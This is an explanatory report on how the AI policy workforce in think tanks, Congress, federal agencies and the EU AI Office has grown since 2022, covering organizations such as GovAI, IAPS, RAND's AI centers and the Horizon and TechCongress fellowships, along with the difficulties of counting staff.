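# The growth of the AI policy workforce in think tanks, legislatures and the EU AI Office since 2022

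## The AI policy workforce and where it worked in 2022

The AI policy workforce consists of people paid to research, draft, advise on or enforce public policy about artificial intelligence. Most work for think tanks, legislatures or government agencies. Since 2024, some have worked for the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The term here excludes lobbyists employed by companies and engineers who build government IT systems.

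OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within a year, governments in Washington, London and Brussels were writing AI rules, and the organizations that advise them were hiring. Estimates of how many people these governments and organizations added depend heavily on whom one counts. So do estimates of how many of the new staff work on the possibility that AI causes a catastrophe, rather than on privacy, copyright, jobs or other AI policy issues.

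### What the work consists of

A think tank is a research organization that tries to inform government decisions. Its staff have no formal power, so they write and try to get the right officials to read their work. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, advertised a policy fellowship in Washington. It said junior think tank staff would help with research, write short pieces and organize events, while more experienced staff could lead projects, publish reports and brief policymakers.

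In 2022, analysts from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, testified before the Senate's Armed Services and Intelligence committees. By CSET's account, the Federal Communications Commission cited its report on inconsistent rules for buying communications technology when the commission banned new sales of such systems. The citation is fairly good evidence that someone read the report. CSET also listed among the year's successes a January 2022 widening of visa rules for technical talent, which it had recommended in 2019 and 2020. This is weaker evidence of its influence, since other groups may have asked for the same change.

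Work in a legislature is closer to the decision and much less specialized. A congressional aide works either in a personal office, which serves one member, or for a committee, which writes bills in one field. Open Philanthropy listed the tasks as researching technology topics, explaining them to members, drafting legislation, preparing hearings and building coalitions, and warned applicants to expect a broad portfolio. Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked at the chipmaker Nvidia, joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office as a fellow in 2022. Fellows serve for a fixed term, and an outside organization often pays them. According to Open Philanthropy, Katz supported the senator's work on technology and energy, as well as the Senate's AI Caucus, a group of senators interested in AI.

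Committee aides also split their time between AI and other subjects. In June 2023, the news site Axios profiled the Democratic staff behind AI legislation, including Alan McQuinn of the House science committee, who had handled AI as one of many technology topics since 2019. He had helped to draft and negotiate the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes American semiconductor manufacturing. A count of AI policy staff should include him, but as someone who works on AI only part of the time.

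Executive agencies carry out laws and write the detailed rules under them. A technology specialist in an agency researches questions for the office's leaders, edits policy documents, briefs colleagues and spends a lot of time getting other agencies to agree on a text. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants who could handle the "social and bureaucratic dynamics" between federal offices as well as the technology. One of its first fellows, Lisa Einstein, went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks and utilities from attack.

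Unlike staff at the other institutions, those at the EU AI Office deal directly with the companies that build the models. The Office enforces part of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under that law since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until August 2, 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Office's officials can therefore spend part of their day reading a company's safety documentation and asking for whatever is missing.

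### Catastrophic risk and the rest of AI policy

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, through misuse, accident or the system's own behavior. A terrorist could misuse a model, for example, by using it to help build a biological weapon. In the last case, an AI pursues aims its developers never intended, and people can no longer stop it.

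Most subjects of AI policy are different from this:

- discrimination, for instance by software that screens job applicants;
- privacy, including facial recognition in public places;
- copyright in the text and images from which models learn;
- the loss of jobs to automation;
- economic and military competition with China;
- the government's own use of AI, from welfare decisions to weapons.

These can also do serious harm, but we separate them because a tenfold increase in staff who work on copyright would not show how many people are preparing for a catastrophe.

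In practice, work on catastrophic risk is hard to separate from other AI policy work. Two analysts could sign the same memo supporting export controls on advanced chips, one because the controls slow China's military and the other because they limit who can train dangerous models. The terminology is also confusing. The AI Act's "high-risk" category mostly covers AI in sensitive settings such as hiring, education and policing, so a specialist in high-risk AI under the Act may never work on catastrophic risk.

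Sorting people by employer can still miscount those who work on catastrophic risk. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit that began at the University of Oxford, has long concentrated on the effects of very advanced AI. Its researchers helped write a 2023 paper on regulating "frontier" models, the most capable ones, which expert witnesses cited to both houses of Congress. But GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* records that in the same period it hired its first staff researcher on the automation of labor. Assigning all of GovAI to catastrophic risk would therefore make the count a little too high, while skipping general-purpose think tanks would miss anyone there who studies catastrophes. It is hard to know in advance which error is larger.

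### Heads, full-time equivalents, stock and flow

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two half-time workers make one FTE. Stock is the number of people in post on a given date, and flow is the number who enter or leave over a period.

A hypothetical think tank begins the year with one analyst who works only on AI and two who spend half their time on it. That is three people, or two full-time equivalents (FTEs). Four full-time AI fellows join during the year, and three of them leave before December, so the year ends with four people, or three FTEs. The think tank could truthfully announce four new AI fellows, or tell a donor that seven people had worked on AI there that year, although its capacity grew by only one FTE.

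Published figures can also be misread by confusing the number of people who joined over a period with the number working at one time. TechCongress, a program that places technologists in congressional offices, reported that it had sent 65 fellows to Congress since 2016. Its announcement is undated, but it cites a 2021 survey and refers to Nancy Pelosi as Speaker of the House, a post she gave up in January 2023. The 65 fellows were therefore placed over five or six years, and many had presumably moved on. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff at its third anniversary, in early 2022, and 21 people joined during that year. Adding the two numbers does not give the staff at the end of 2022, because the sum ignores everyone who left.

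### The field in late 2022

CSET was probably the most visible AI policy employer in Washington. It opened in January 2019 with Open Philanthropy as its main funder, and one of its founding aims was to prepare its staff for government careers. Its 50-odd full-time employees were not all AI specialists, since CSET also studied cybersecurity and biotechnology.

GovAI was smaller and had been independent for less time. It left Oxford University in 2021 and expected the move to make hiring and fundraising more flexible. In 2022 it took in 12 seasonal fellows, early-career researchers who spend three months on a project. Their combined work equals three full-time equivalents over a year, so headcount overstates the program's labor by a factor of four.

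In London, the Ada Lovelace Institute studied how data and AI affect ordinary people. In May 2022 it had 24 staff across research, policy, public engagement and communications (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2022). It had also run a Brussels office since 2021 to influence the draft AI Act. In *The Ada Lovelace Institute in 2022*, its director reported that the European Parliament's text reflected some of the institute's recommendations, including a duty to consult groups affected by AI (Kind, 2022). She was writing on December 20, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, but did not mention chatbots or catastrophic risks. Her review of the year focused on biometrics and data governance, and her plans for 2023 included genomics, the legacy of pandemic technologies and a survey of public attitudes to AI.

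Congress had little technical staff, having closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, started TechCongress in 2015 to help fill the gap, and its first fellows arrived in early 2016. By TechCongress's count, only seven of 3,500 legislative staff had formal technology training when it began. TechCongress had an interest in a low number, and the count depends on the definition of "formal training", but even several times as many would be a small share of the staff.

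The newest arrivals were the fellows Open Philanthropy had recruited with its 2021 advertisement. Remco Zwetsloot, who had earlier led a team at CSET, ran the program and then turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, as he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). The 2022 class, now often called the first Horizon fellows, had 15 members, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. According to Open Philanthropy's published list, seven of the AI fellows went to think tanks, two to the Senate and one to an agency.

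That list also shows that people's tasks can't be reliably inferred from their funder. Open Philanthropy said the program's purpose concerned the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society. But Michael Yang went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in civic technology, and Krystal Jackson joined a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. Neither placement was clearly about catastrophic risk, though Jackson's may have touched on it.

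The EU AI Office did not exist in 2022. The European Commission established it through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). In late 2022 the Commission had officials who had worked on the draft AI Act, but nobody whose job was to enforce it, because it was not yet law. Any count of the Office's staff therefore starts from zero, although some of the people who later joined may have come from elsewhere in the Commission.

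The many other employers included Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, general-purpose think tanks in Washington that each took at least one of the AI fellows of 2022. No census of the whole workforce exists for that year. For the safety-focused part, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 100 full-time equivalents in non-technical work.

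### Why demand rose after ChatGPT

The immediate effect in Congress was that members wanted explanations and leaders wanted a bill. By June 2023, Axios reported, the Senate was taking the lead on comprehensive AI legislation, and House science committee staff had spent six months meeting companies and academics. In May, about 60 lawmakers had attended a briefing with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Axios named 11 Democratic aides who mattered for AI policy. They included the Senate majority leader's national security adviser, who was listed first, a mathematician on a fellowship, and an aide about to leave for an agency. The list was one journalist's selection, and Republican aides were to follow in a separate article, but it suggests that Congress first met the new demand by giving more work to people it already had.

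In Europe, the AI Act was already in negotiation when ChatGPT appeared. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had concentrated on particular uses of AI, so negotiators now had to decide what to require of models with no single use. GovAI described a flurry of last-minute controversy over this question in 2023. The EU also needed officials who could judge whether developers had complied with rules for such models.

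Other governments added to the demand that year. Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit, which 28 countries attended, and launched a national AI Safety Institute. In the United States, an executive order directed agencies to study and manage many AI risks. GovAI lent staff to the British technology department, doubled its seasonal fellows from 12 to 24, and saw more job openings in AI governance than ever before. It also thought governments and companies were struggling to hire or train the experts they needed. GovAI trains such experts, so it had reason to stress the shortage, but the summit, the institute and the order did need staff.

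ChatGPT does not explain all of the growth, though. Applications for Open Philanthropy's fellowship closed in September 2021, more than a year before the chatbot's release, and CSET made most or all of its 21 hires of 2022 before anyone outside OpenAI could have reacted to the release. The US government already had other reasons to want AI expertise, including the chip export controls it expanded in October 2022. Simply comparing headcounts before and after November 2022 will therefore overstate ChatGPT's effect on hiring.

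## New AI programs at think tanks

After ChatGPT's release, think tanks could expand faster than governments because a donor can pay for a new analyst without a budget vote. Some of the new staff joined new organizations. Others joined new AI centers at large institutions or took AI posts in existing technology or security teams.

All three cases start with funding from a grant, a gift or a research contract, much of which pays salaries. The new staff then publish reports and brief officials, often with help from colleagues who used to work in government. The cases differ in how much a think tank has to set up before publishing its first report, and in how easily an outsider can count the people doing the work.

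### New organizations

*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several AI groups that had appeared in the city within a few months. One was the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which began publishing research in late September 2023. Its money came from Rethink Priorities, a think tank linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI catastrophe one of its main concerns. Rethink Priorities had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 to study AI governance.

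IAPS was not an entirely new group when it launched. Renan Araujo, who runs its training and events, had been a research manager for AI and emerging technologies at Rethink Priorities, according to his IAPS staff biography. A count that treated everyone at a new think tank as an addition to the field would include people who had only changed employers.

*Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support*, an Open Philanthropy grant apparently from January 2024, provided $2,916,898 for salaries and other operating costs. A second Open Philanthropy grant, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support April 2024* (2024), added $828,049. Grants like these don't translate directly into a number of jobs. If one employee cost $150,000 a year with overhead, which is only a guess, the two grants would pay for about 25 years of work, such as 12 people for two years or 25 people for one.

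A new organization also needs accountants, payroll and a board. IAPS gets these from Rethink Priorities, its fiscal sponsor (an established charity that takes legal responsibility for a project). According to IAPS, Rethink Priorities' operations department serves the think tank and its board oversees it. This lets a young think tank spend more of its early grants on researchers. It also means that a headcount for IAPS can leave out Rethink Priorities staff who spend part of their week on it.

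IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* described three teams. One studied American AI regulation, including how an agency for advanced AI might work. Another studied compute governance, the use of chips and data centers to control AI, focusing on American export restrictions. The third covered China and international agreements. Staff wrote long studies from their own research agendas and quick briefings at decision-makers' request. Some of this work is not public, so outsiders can't judge its quality or influence.

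By the end of 2025 IAPS was doing much more in person in Washington. Jenny Marron, a former official at the National Security Council and the State Department, had joined in October 2024 to lead policy and engagement, and IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron* announced her promotion to executive director. In its review of the year, IAPS (2025) counted eight major reports, more than 40 media features and ten new staff. It also traced parts of two bills in Congress to its research: the Chip Security Act to its work on location verification, which means checking where an exported chip has ended up, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act to its proposal to reward or protect whistleblowers who report smuggling. These claims are more convincing than a general claim of influence because anyone can compare the bills with the reports, but the bills may not become law.

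Daniel Colson, who had earlier founded a cryptocurrency company, launched the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in August 2023 with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. He told Matsakis that it focused on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AIPI pays polling firms to ask American voters about AI, then takes the results to journalists and lawmakers. A poll takes less time than a policy study, which may be why AIPI could report meetings with two dozen lawmakers after about two months.

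The size of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is hard to establish because its website names only Colson, who leads it, under "Our Team" and probably doesn't list everyone who works there. Colson also runs the AI Policy Network, a separate nonprofit that lobbies. This report counts the network's lobbyists in the AI policy workforce because they don't work for a company, but a count of think tank staff alone would miss them.

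Matsakis also wrote about Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had no grant funding. Eric Gastfriend, who runs a telehealth company, said he was paying for it entirely himself. Matsakis argued that IAPS and AIPI belonged to one ideological tradition, and that lawmakers would also need to hear from people outside it.

Some specialized organizations less visible in Washington have also grown. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which researches legal questions and advises governments, grew from 20 core staff at the start of 2025 to 28 at the end, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Its director, Christoph Winter, gave the EU AI Office legal advice on the code of practice for general-purpose models and testified before the European Parliament.

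### RAND's AI centers

RAND, an American research organization known for its work on defense, already had administrators, office space and contacts across the government when it opened its Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP). The founding director, Jeff Alstott, had handled technology and national security at the National Security Council and technology competition at the White House science office, according to SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a profile on a Singaporean government website. TASP studied how AI, biotechnology and other technologies with both civilian and military uses change the threats countries face. A second new center, the Meselson Center, worked on biological threats.

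On October 1, 2025, RAND merged the two into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). Its founding director, Sella Nevo, had led a team at Google that used machine learning to forecast floods. He still held the post in July 2026, when RAND published an interview with him. By late 2026, RAND listed Steph Guerra as director.

RAND divides the center's research into eight areas:

- technology policy and governance, including specific legal options;
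- compute, or how much computing power advanced AI needs and how governments could use it as a lever;
- AI and energy;
- AI security, which includes protecting models from theft and assessing their hacking abilities;
- the use of AI in biology;
- resilience to biological disasters;
- mirror biology, the study of a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules that could endanger people, animals and plants;
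- "AI analysts", systems that would do the center's own research faster and on a larger scale.

At least two of these, biological resilience and mirror biology, are not mainly about AI. The last could eventually make staff numbers a poor measure of how much research a think tank can do.

RAND's public *Staff* page lists seven people, all in the center's leadership, and does not give a full headcount. Guerra directs the center, while Bill Zito leads its research on AI policy, Henry Willis on biological risk and Erich Devendorf on AI security. The other three run operations, such as recruitment, events and finance. The page is undated, but it must be later than the July interview because it names Guerra as director.

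RAND wrote in a job advertisement, *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, that the center and its predecessors had grown to "about 75 full-time staff" in less than three years. The associate director would direct ten operations and administrative staff, which leaves roughly 65 people in research, engineering and senior management. The vacancy was open on May 6, 2026, when the job-listing site Jobera (2026) last updated its page on RAND.

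The number who work on AI policy must be lower than 65, because the 65 include biosecurity researchers who may have little to do with AI. RAND does not publish the split, but it wrote in another job advertisement that the head of its AI security portfolio would manage 15 to 30 people, on work ranging from policy analysis to building technical infrastructure. Some of these people are engineers, who are borderline cases of policy staff. The total of 75 leaves out part-timers and researchers elsewhere in RAND who join a CAST project for a few months.

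Many of the posts are temporary. Jobera listed 11 vacancies at RAND, including nine at CAST that were all for fixed terms. An AI policy resident would earn between $111,000 and $183,000 a year. The AI security lead would have a renewable three-year term. Donors support much of the center's research, and fixed terms suit funding that may not last. RAND could also use them to shrink the center fairly quickly without dismissing anyone, so its present size is a poor guide to its size in 2029.

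The center's publications are as mixed as its staff. For a study of catastrophic risk, its researchers and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 1,100 AI tools for biology from 76 countries. They selected 57 of the most capable for closer analysis and put 13 in the highest category of concern because someone could misuse them to help make a biological weapon. Many of the riskiest tools were open source, so anyone could download them. Outside catastrophic risk, a report on electricity for data centers identified 66 barriers to expanding the American grid and estimated that removing them could add 92 to 297 gigawatts by 2030. A third report, on respirators and air cleaning in a pandemic, had little to do with AI policy.

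Researchers at a RAND center that works on catastrophic risks also examined six ways AI could lead to war, such as by tempting a state to attack before a rival pulled ahead. They concluded that AI was unlikely to cause a major war directly, because nuclear deterrence and leaders' usual caution in a crisis would still apply.

Some staff deal with officials as part of their job, and others do so full time. RAND's *Research Lead* advertised a post in AI security policy whose holder would lead the center's dealings with the White House, regulators and foreign governments, organize briefings and turn technical findings into recommendations. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo, the director of CAST, said the center had advised the US government and AI companies on building data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. It also tests AI models for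 biological dangers in a project with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Nevo called CAST "pivotal" to American policy. He was not a neutral judge, but the center clearly had access to people in government.

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI is separate from CAST. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. The center began as a RAND "initiative", as Mitre and Predd called it in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. RAND later listed Joel Predd among its research leaders as the center's director. Emma Borden, the associate director, came from the Defense Department, where she worked on Russia, Ukraine and the Middle East between 2021 and 2025, according to RAND's *Emma Borden*.

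This second center studies what governments should do if AGI arrives, how it might change relations between states and how to plan for it now. Its methods include a game called "Day After", in which officials, executives and academics play through a crisis caused by advanced AI and decide how to respond. The games involve officials in the research itself, whereas researchers usually finish a report and then look for officials to read it. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of these simulations but gives no headcount for the center.

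Both centers belong to RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division. Matan Chorev became its head in March 2026 (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026). He had been the second-ranking official in the State Department's policy planning staff. Chorev, Borden, Alstott and Marron all brought government experience to think tanks. Their experience helps the think tanks reach officials, but some of this hiring moves skilled people from one part of the AI policy workforce to another. If an official who handled AI moves to a think tank and the agency leaves the post empty, the total workforce does not change.

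### AI posts in existing teams

An established program already has a director, administrators and contacts, so a grant for one AI project may pay for a single analyst or part of a senior researcher's time. Growth of this kind is the hardest to measure because it can happen without a launch announcement.

*Program Staff*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists people by program, which makes it hard to tell who works on AI. One is a coordinator and research assistant in the Strategic Technologies Program, and another manages programs in the Economic Security and Technology Department. Either could spend most of the year on AI or none of it. An analyst of chip exports may work on AI policy every day without having "AI" in their title. Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment present the same problem, so counting AI staff at any of these institutions would require asking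 people how they spend their time.

Fellowships can add people without adding permanent posts, as Open Philanthropy's did in 2022. IAPS later placed some of its own fellows at other organizations. According to IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows*, Sven Herrmann, a mathematician who had managed research operations at Oxford, joined the European team of The Future Society, another AI governance organization. He worked on preventing serious AI incidents by learning from other industries, and both organizations could reasonably include him in their headcounts.

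Secondary affiliations cause a similar problem, because adding up names from staff pages would count people with two posts twice. For example, Markus Anderljung directs policy and research at GovAI and is an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that works on defense. Dave Banerjee researches compute policy at IAPS and manages research at ERA Cambridge, which trains people in AI governance.

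Publications are also a poor guide to who works at a think tank. Sam Manning of GovAI wrote a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-focused think tank, on how the Labor Department could track AI's effects on jobs. A reader who saw only the publisher might think the foundation employs an AI labor specialist. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* is a project, still in a test version, to record who works on what across think tanks, companies and government. It may eventually reduce this double counting.

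Figures for specialized organizations are easier to find, but they measure different things:

| Organization | Start | Latest dated headcount | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND CAST | October 2025, from two earlier centers | About 75 full-time, including biosecurity and operations (May 2026) | AI policy and security, compute, energy, biological risk |
| RAND Center for the Geopolitics of AGI | Not stated | Not stated | National security, strategy, crisis games |
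| IAPS | September 2023 (first research) | Total not stated; 10 joined during 2025 | Chips, frontier security, China |
| AIPI | August 2023 | Total not stated; website names the director only | Polling, advanced AI |
| LawAI | Not stated | 28 core staff (end of 2025) | Law and regulation |
| GovAI, London | About 2016 | 40 full-time, including visitors (end of 2025) | Risk management, economics, regulation |
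| Ada Lovelace Institute, London | Before 2022 | 24 (May 2022) | Effects of data and AI on ordinary people |

CAST, GovAI and LawAI together had roughly 140 staff between the end of 2025 and May 2026. Some were biosecurity researchers, administrators or visitors on one-year posts, so the three organizations had considerably fewer permanent AI policy specialists.

### How think tanks train their own recruits

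GovAI now trains more people in a year than it employs. In its three-month Seasonal Fellowship, each fellow chooses a research project, works on it under a supervisor, attends seminars and meets potential employers. In 2025, GovAI ran two groups in London, starting in January and July, and its first in Washington in October.

The number of participants is less clear. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that a record 74 people had joined the full-time program, but the chapter on talent gives 81, an increase of 125 percent on the year before. GovAI does not explain the difference. The lower figure may leave out part-timers or people who withdrew, but this is a guess. By either count, the program grew more than sixfold in three years, from three full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 18 or 20.

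Applications to GovAI rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, so it accepted roughly one in every 220 to 240. IAPS was about as selective, with 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants. Many people want to enter the field, or at least to try, but these figures aren't evidence that thousands of qualified candidates were turned away, because applying takes little effort and the same person can apply to several programs. Banerjee attended GovAI's summer fellowship, the IAPS fellowship and two technical training programs before IAPS hired him, so he would be counted four times if each program counted its graduates separately.

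GovAI reports that about 60 percent of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields. The share in the AI policy workforce is probably lower, since GovAI's examples of destinations include Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as the UK's AI Security Institute and several think tanks. The figure also doesn't measure how much the fellowship helped, because people chosen over more than 200 other applicants might have found such jobs anyway, and GovAI does not compare them with applicants who narrowly missed out.

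GovAI offers one-year visiting posts, called Research Scholar posts, for people who want more than three months. It supported 15 Research Scholars in 2025. It also lent some staff that year to the British technology department and to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It gave permanent research posts to three former scholars. Another program, a 12-week part-time policy course, had 16 graduates. They have learned about AI policy but have not held a job in it, so they shouldn't count as part of the workforce until they do.

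GovAI itself also grew, from about 30 full-time staff at the start of 2025 to 40 at the end, and its research team went from 11 to 17. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024. About 60 percent went to staff and fellows, and another fifth to facilities, including a move from Oxford to central London. GovAI also named 11 new people in operations, including two hiring specialists and a lawyer. Running a large training program takes administrators, so a think tank's headcount can rise much faster than the number of people who study policy.

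GovAI's researchers worked on both ordinary and catastrophic risks that year. Amelia Michael compared the cost of a data center in the United States with one in the United Arab Emirates and found little difference. Luca Righetti estimated that if AI enabled many more science graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and plan attacks with them, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker could rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. Reviewers thought such forecasts very uncertain. Anderljung helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models. GovAI's fellows can therefore see up close how research becomes rules, though many of them will go on to work on topics other than catastrophic risk.

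For 2026, GovAI planned about 100 fellowship places, a new office in Washington and a course for US congressional and agency staff. It also planned to train people in communications, fundraising and operations, because employers in the field increasingly wanted non-research staff.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

Unlike most of these research organizations, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) set out to ask Congress directly for strong AI safety legislation. It began with a team of three: Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Jason Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. Its first funding came from the Lightspeed Grants program and private donors, but *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* described the group as short of funds while it was advertising for an analyst and a communications director.

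Green-Lowe later became executive director. In 2025 he wrote in *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* that the usual donors had declined to keep funding CAIP and that it would have to close unless it found money within 30 days. He warned that closing would damage its relationships in Congress and make it harder for later advocates to be heard. The appeal failed, and CAIP shut down.

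In an online discussion afterwards, Green-Lowe agreed with a commenter that the main cause was Larsen's loss of interest in the project, which was mostly for private reasons but which donors concerned about AI catastrophe had taken far too seriously as a sign of CAIP's worth. Green-Lowe thought the donors could make that mistake partly because they had no formal criteria for awarding grants. Another former employee gave more weight to CAIP's own errors, especially hiring too quickly and putting people in unsuitable jobs. The two explanations are compatible, since a donor who already doubted the staff might well see a founder's departure as confirmation.

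GovAI and LawAI together added about 18 people in the year that CAIP closed, so donors were still funding AI policy work, including work on extreme risks. But a small group that lost donors' confidence had few other sources of money. RAND, by contrast, lists nearly 20 philanthropic supporters for the division that houses its AI centers, and the centers also have the backing of a large institution.

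## How fellowships place technologists in Congress and federal agencies

Fellowships let congressional offices and federal agencies bring in technologists despite limits on their own hiring. A think tank can hire another AI analyst if a donor pays for it, but a senator has a limited staff budget, and a federal agency usually has to fill a post through the civil service. In a fellowship, an outside organization recruits a technologist, pays the salary and lends the person to a government office for about a year. The office gets help it might not otherwise afford, and the fellow learns whether government work suits them.

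The Horizon Fellowship, which grew out of Open Philanthropy's 2021 program, recruits mainly for AI and biotechnology and places people in Congress, agencies and think tanks. TechCongress covers technology in general and places fellows only in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has also sent AI fellows to Congress, and the federal government runs its own program, the Presidential Innovation Fellows.

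### From application to first day

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for the class that will start work in 2027. Applicants choose one of three tracks: the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. They don't need policy experience, but competitive candidates usually know their technology well from a job, research or serious private study. Horizon hires at three levels:

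| Level | Usual experience | First term | Base salary | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 | Think tanks only |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 | All three tracks |
| Senior fellow (new for 2027) | 12 years or more, with leadership experience | 12 months | $190,000 or more | All three tracks |

Horizon adds $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. Junior fellows can only go to think tanks, so some Horizon fellows never work in government during their term.

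Applications for the Horizon Institute for Public Service's 2027 fellowship class closed on August 30, 2026. Candidates answer written questions, go through interviews and do a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. From January to March, fellows train part-time in a course that Horizon says lasts ten weeks. They learn how the federal government works and practice writing policy memos. The course is remote, so fellows can keep a job or finish a degree, and it ends with a weekend in Washington where they meet people working in technology policy.

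In April and May the fellows look for a host office, which can be a congressional office, agency or think tank. Horizon introduces them to offices, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews, but the office decides whom to take and the fellow decides which offer to accept. Most fellows get several offers, and Horizon puts its matching rate at nearly 100 percent. The high rate is understandable, since Horizon has already picked its fellows carefully and an office risks little by accepting someone whose salary it doesn't pay.

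The full-time salary begins with the placement, usually in the summer, and the host directs the fellow's work from then on. Fellows can apply to renew for a second term, and Horizon funds them for up to two years in total.

The process takes nearly a year, so someone who applied in August 2026 because of that summer's AI news will join a government office in the summer of 2027, when the office may have different problems. Horizon seems to have recognized this. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a second program for people who already have relevant experience and can start almost immediately. It places them in executive branch offices that work on AI security, and applications closed on July 22, 2026.

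Horizon's rapid response program pays $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and senior fellows start at $250,000. The regular fellowship pays $130,000 to people with three or more years of experience, so Horizon evidently expects to pay much more for staff who need no training. For the rapid response program, Horizon preferred people who held or had held a security clearance, since a new clearance takes time. The announcement gave no target for the number of fellows.

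TechCongress, by contrast, brings its fellows to Washington before they find an office. They arrive in January, spend three weeks in orientation, then interview with congressional offices during February and March, according to TechCongress (2026). The orientation covers committees, the path of a bill, memo writing and how to plan a hearing. Former fellows explain the bills they worked on, and the new fellows visit the Congressional Research Service, which answers research questions for members and their staff. After the interviews, equal numbers of fellows join Democratic and Republican offices.

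TechCongress applicants write essays and a policy memo, and those who advance go through several rounds of interviews before the program contacts their references (Khan, 2026, *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*). Many arrive without government experience. Khan, who manages recruitment, considers this an advantage for many of them because they bring other ways of solving problems. She has an interest in encouraging applicants, but one purpose of the fellowship is to bring in people whom Congress would not normally hire.

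### Daily work in a host office

In Congress, fellows do much the same work as junior and mid-level aides, including writing a lot of letters and memos. A memo typically summarizes an issue for a member and recommends a response. A fellow might also help choose the witnesses and write the questions for a hearing.

According to TechCongress (2025), its fellows supported Senator John Thune's AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023, which would have required companies to assess the effects of their AI systems. Others helped organize a hearing on American chip manufacturing with the chief executives of Intel and Micron. Fellows also created an electronic system for submitting bills and a digital signature tool that the House now uses, though people who build such tools are not AI policy staff in the sense used here.

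An office can also change a fellow's tasks as its priorities change, which is a weakness of fellowships as a way to build AI expertise. The sponsor can recruit an AI specialist but can't guarantee that the specialist will spend the year on AI. In October 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign…* (Irwin, 2026) reported that apparently no aide employed directly by a House member worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran was about to recruit one for the Congress that begins in January 2027. He called the post a fellowship even though his office was doing the hiring, so the word doesn't always mean that an outside organization chose the person or pays the salary.

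Pay also varies widely. *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), drew on the group's review of hundreds of Senate fellowships. Most lasted only a year, and most fellows earned far less than permanent staff. Few technologists with a family and a mortgage could accept such terms. Horizon's salaries make it easier for mid-career people to apply, but also make each placement expensive.

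### The law behind a placement

Different rules apply to fellows in agencies and in Congress, and press accounts sometimes confuse them. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 does not appear to authorize nonprofits to pay the salaries of fellows in ordinary congressional offices, although the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* states that it does so for fellows in both Congress and the president's administration.

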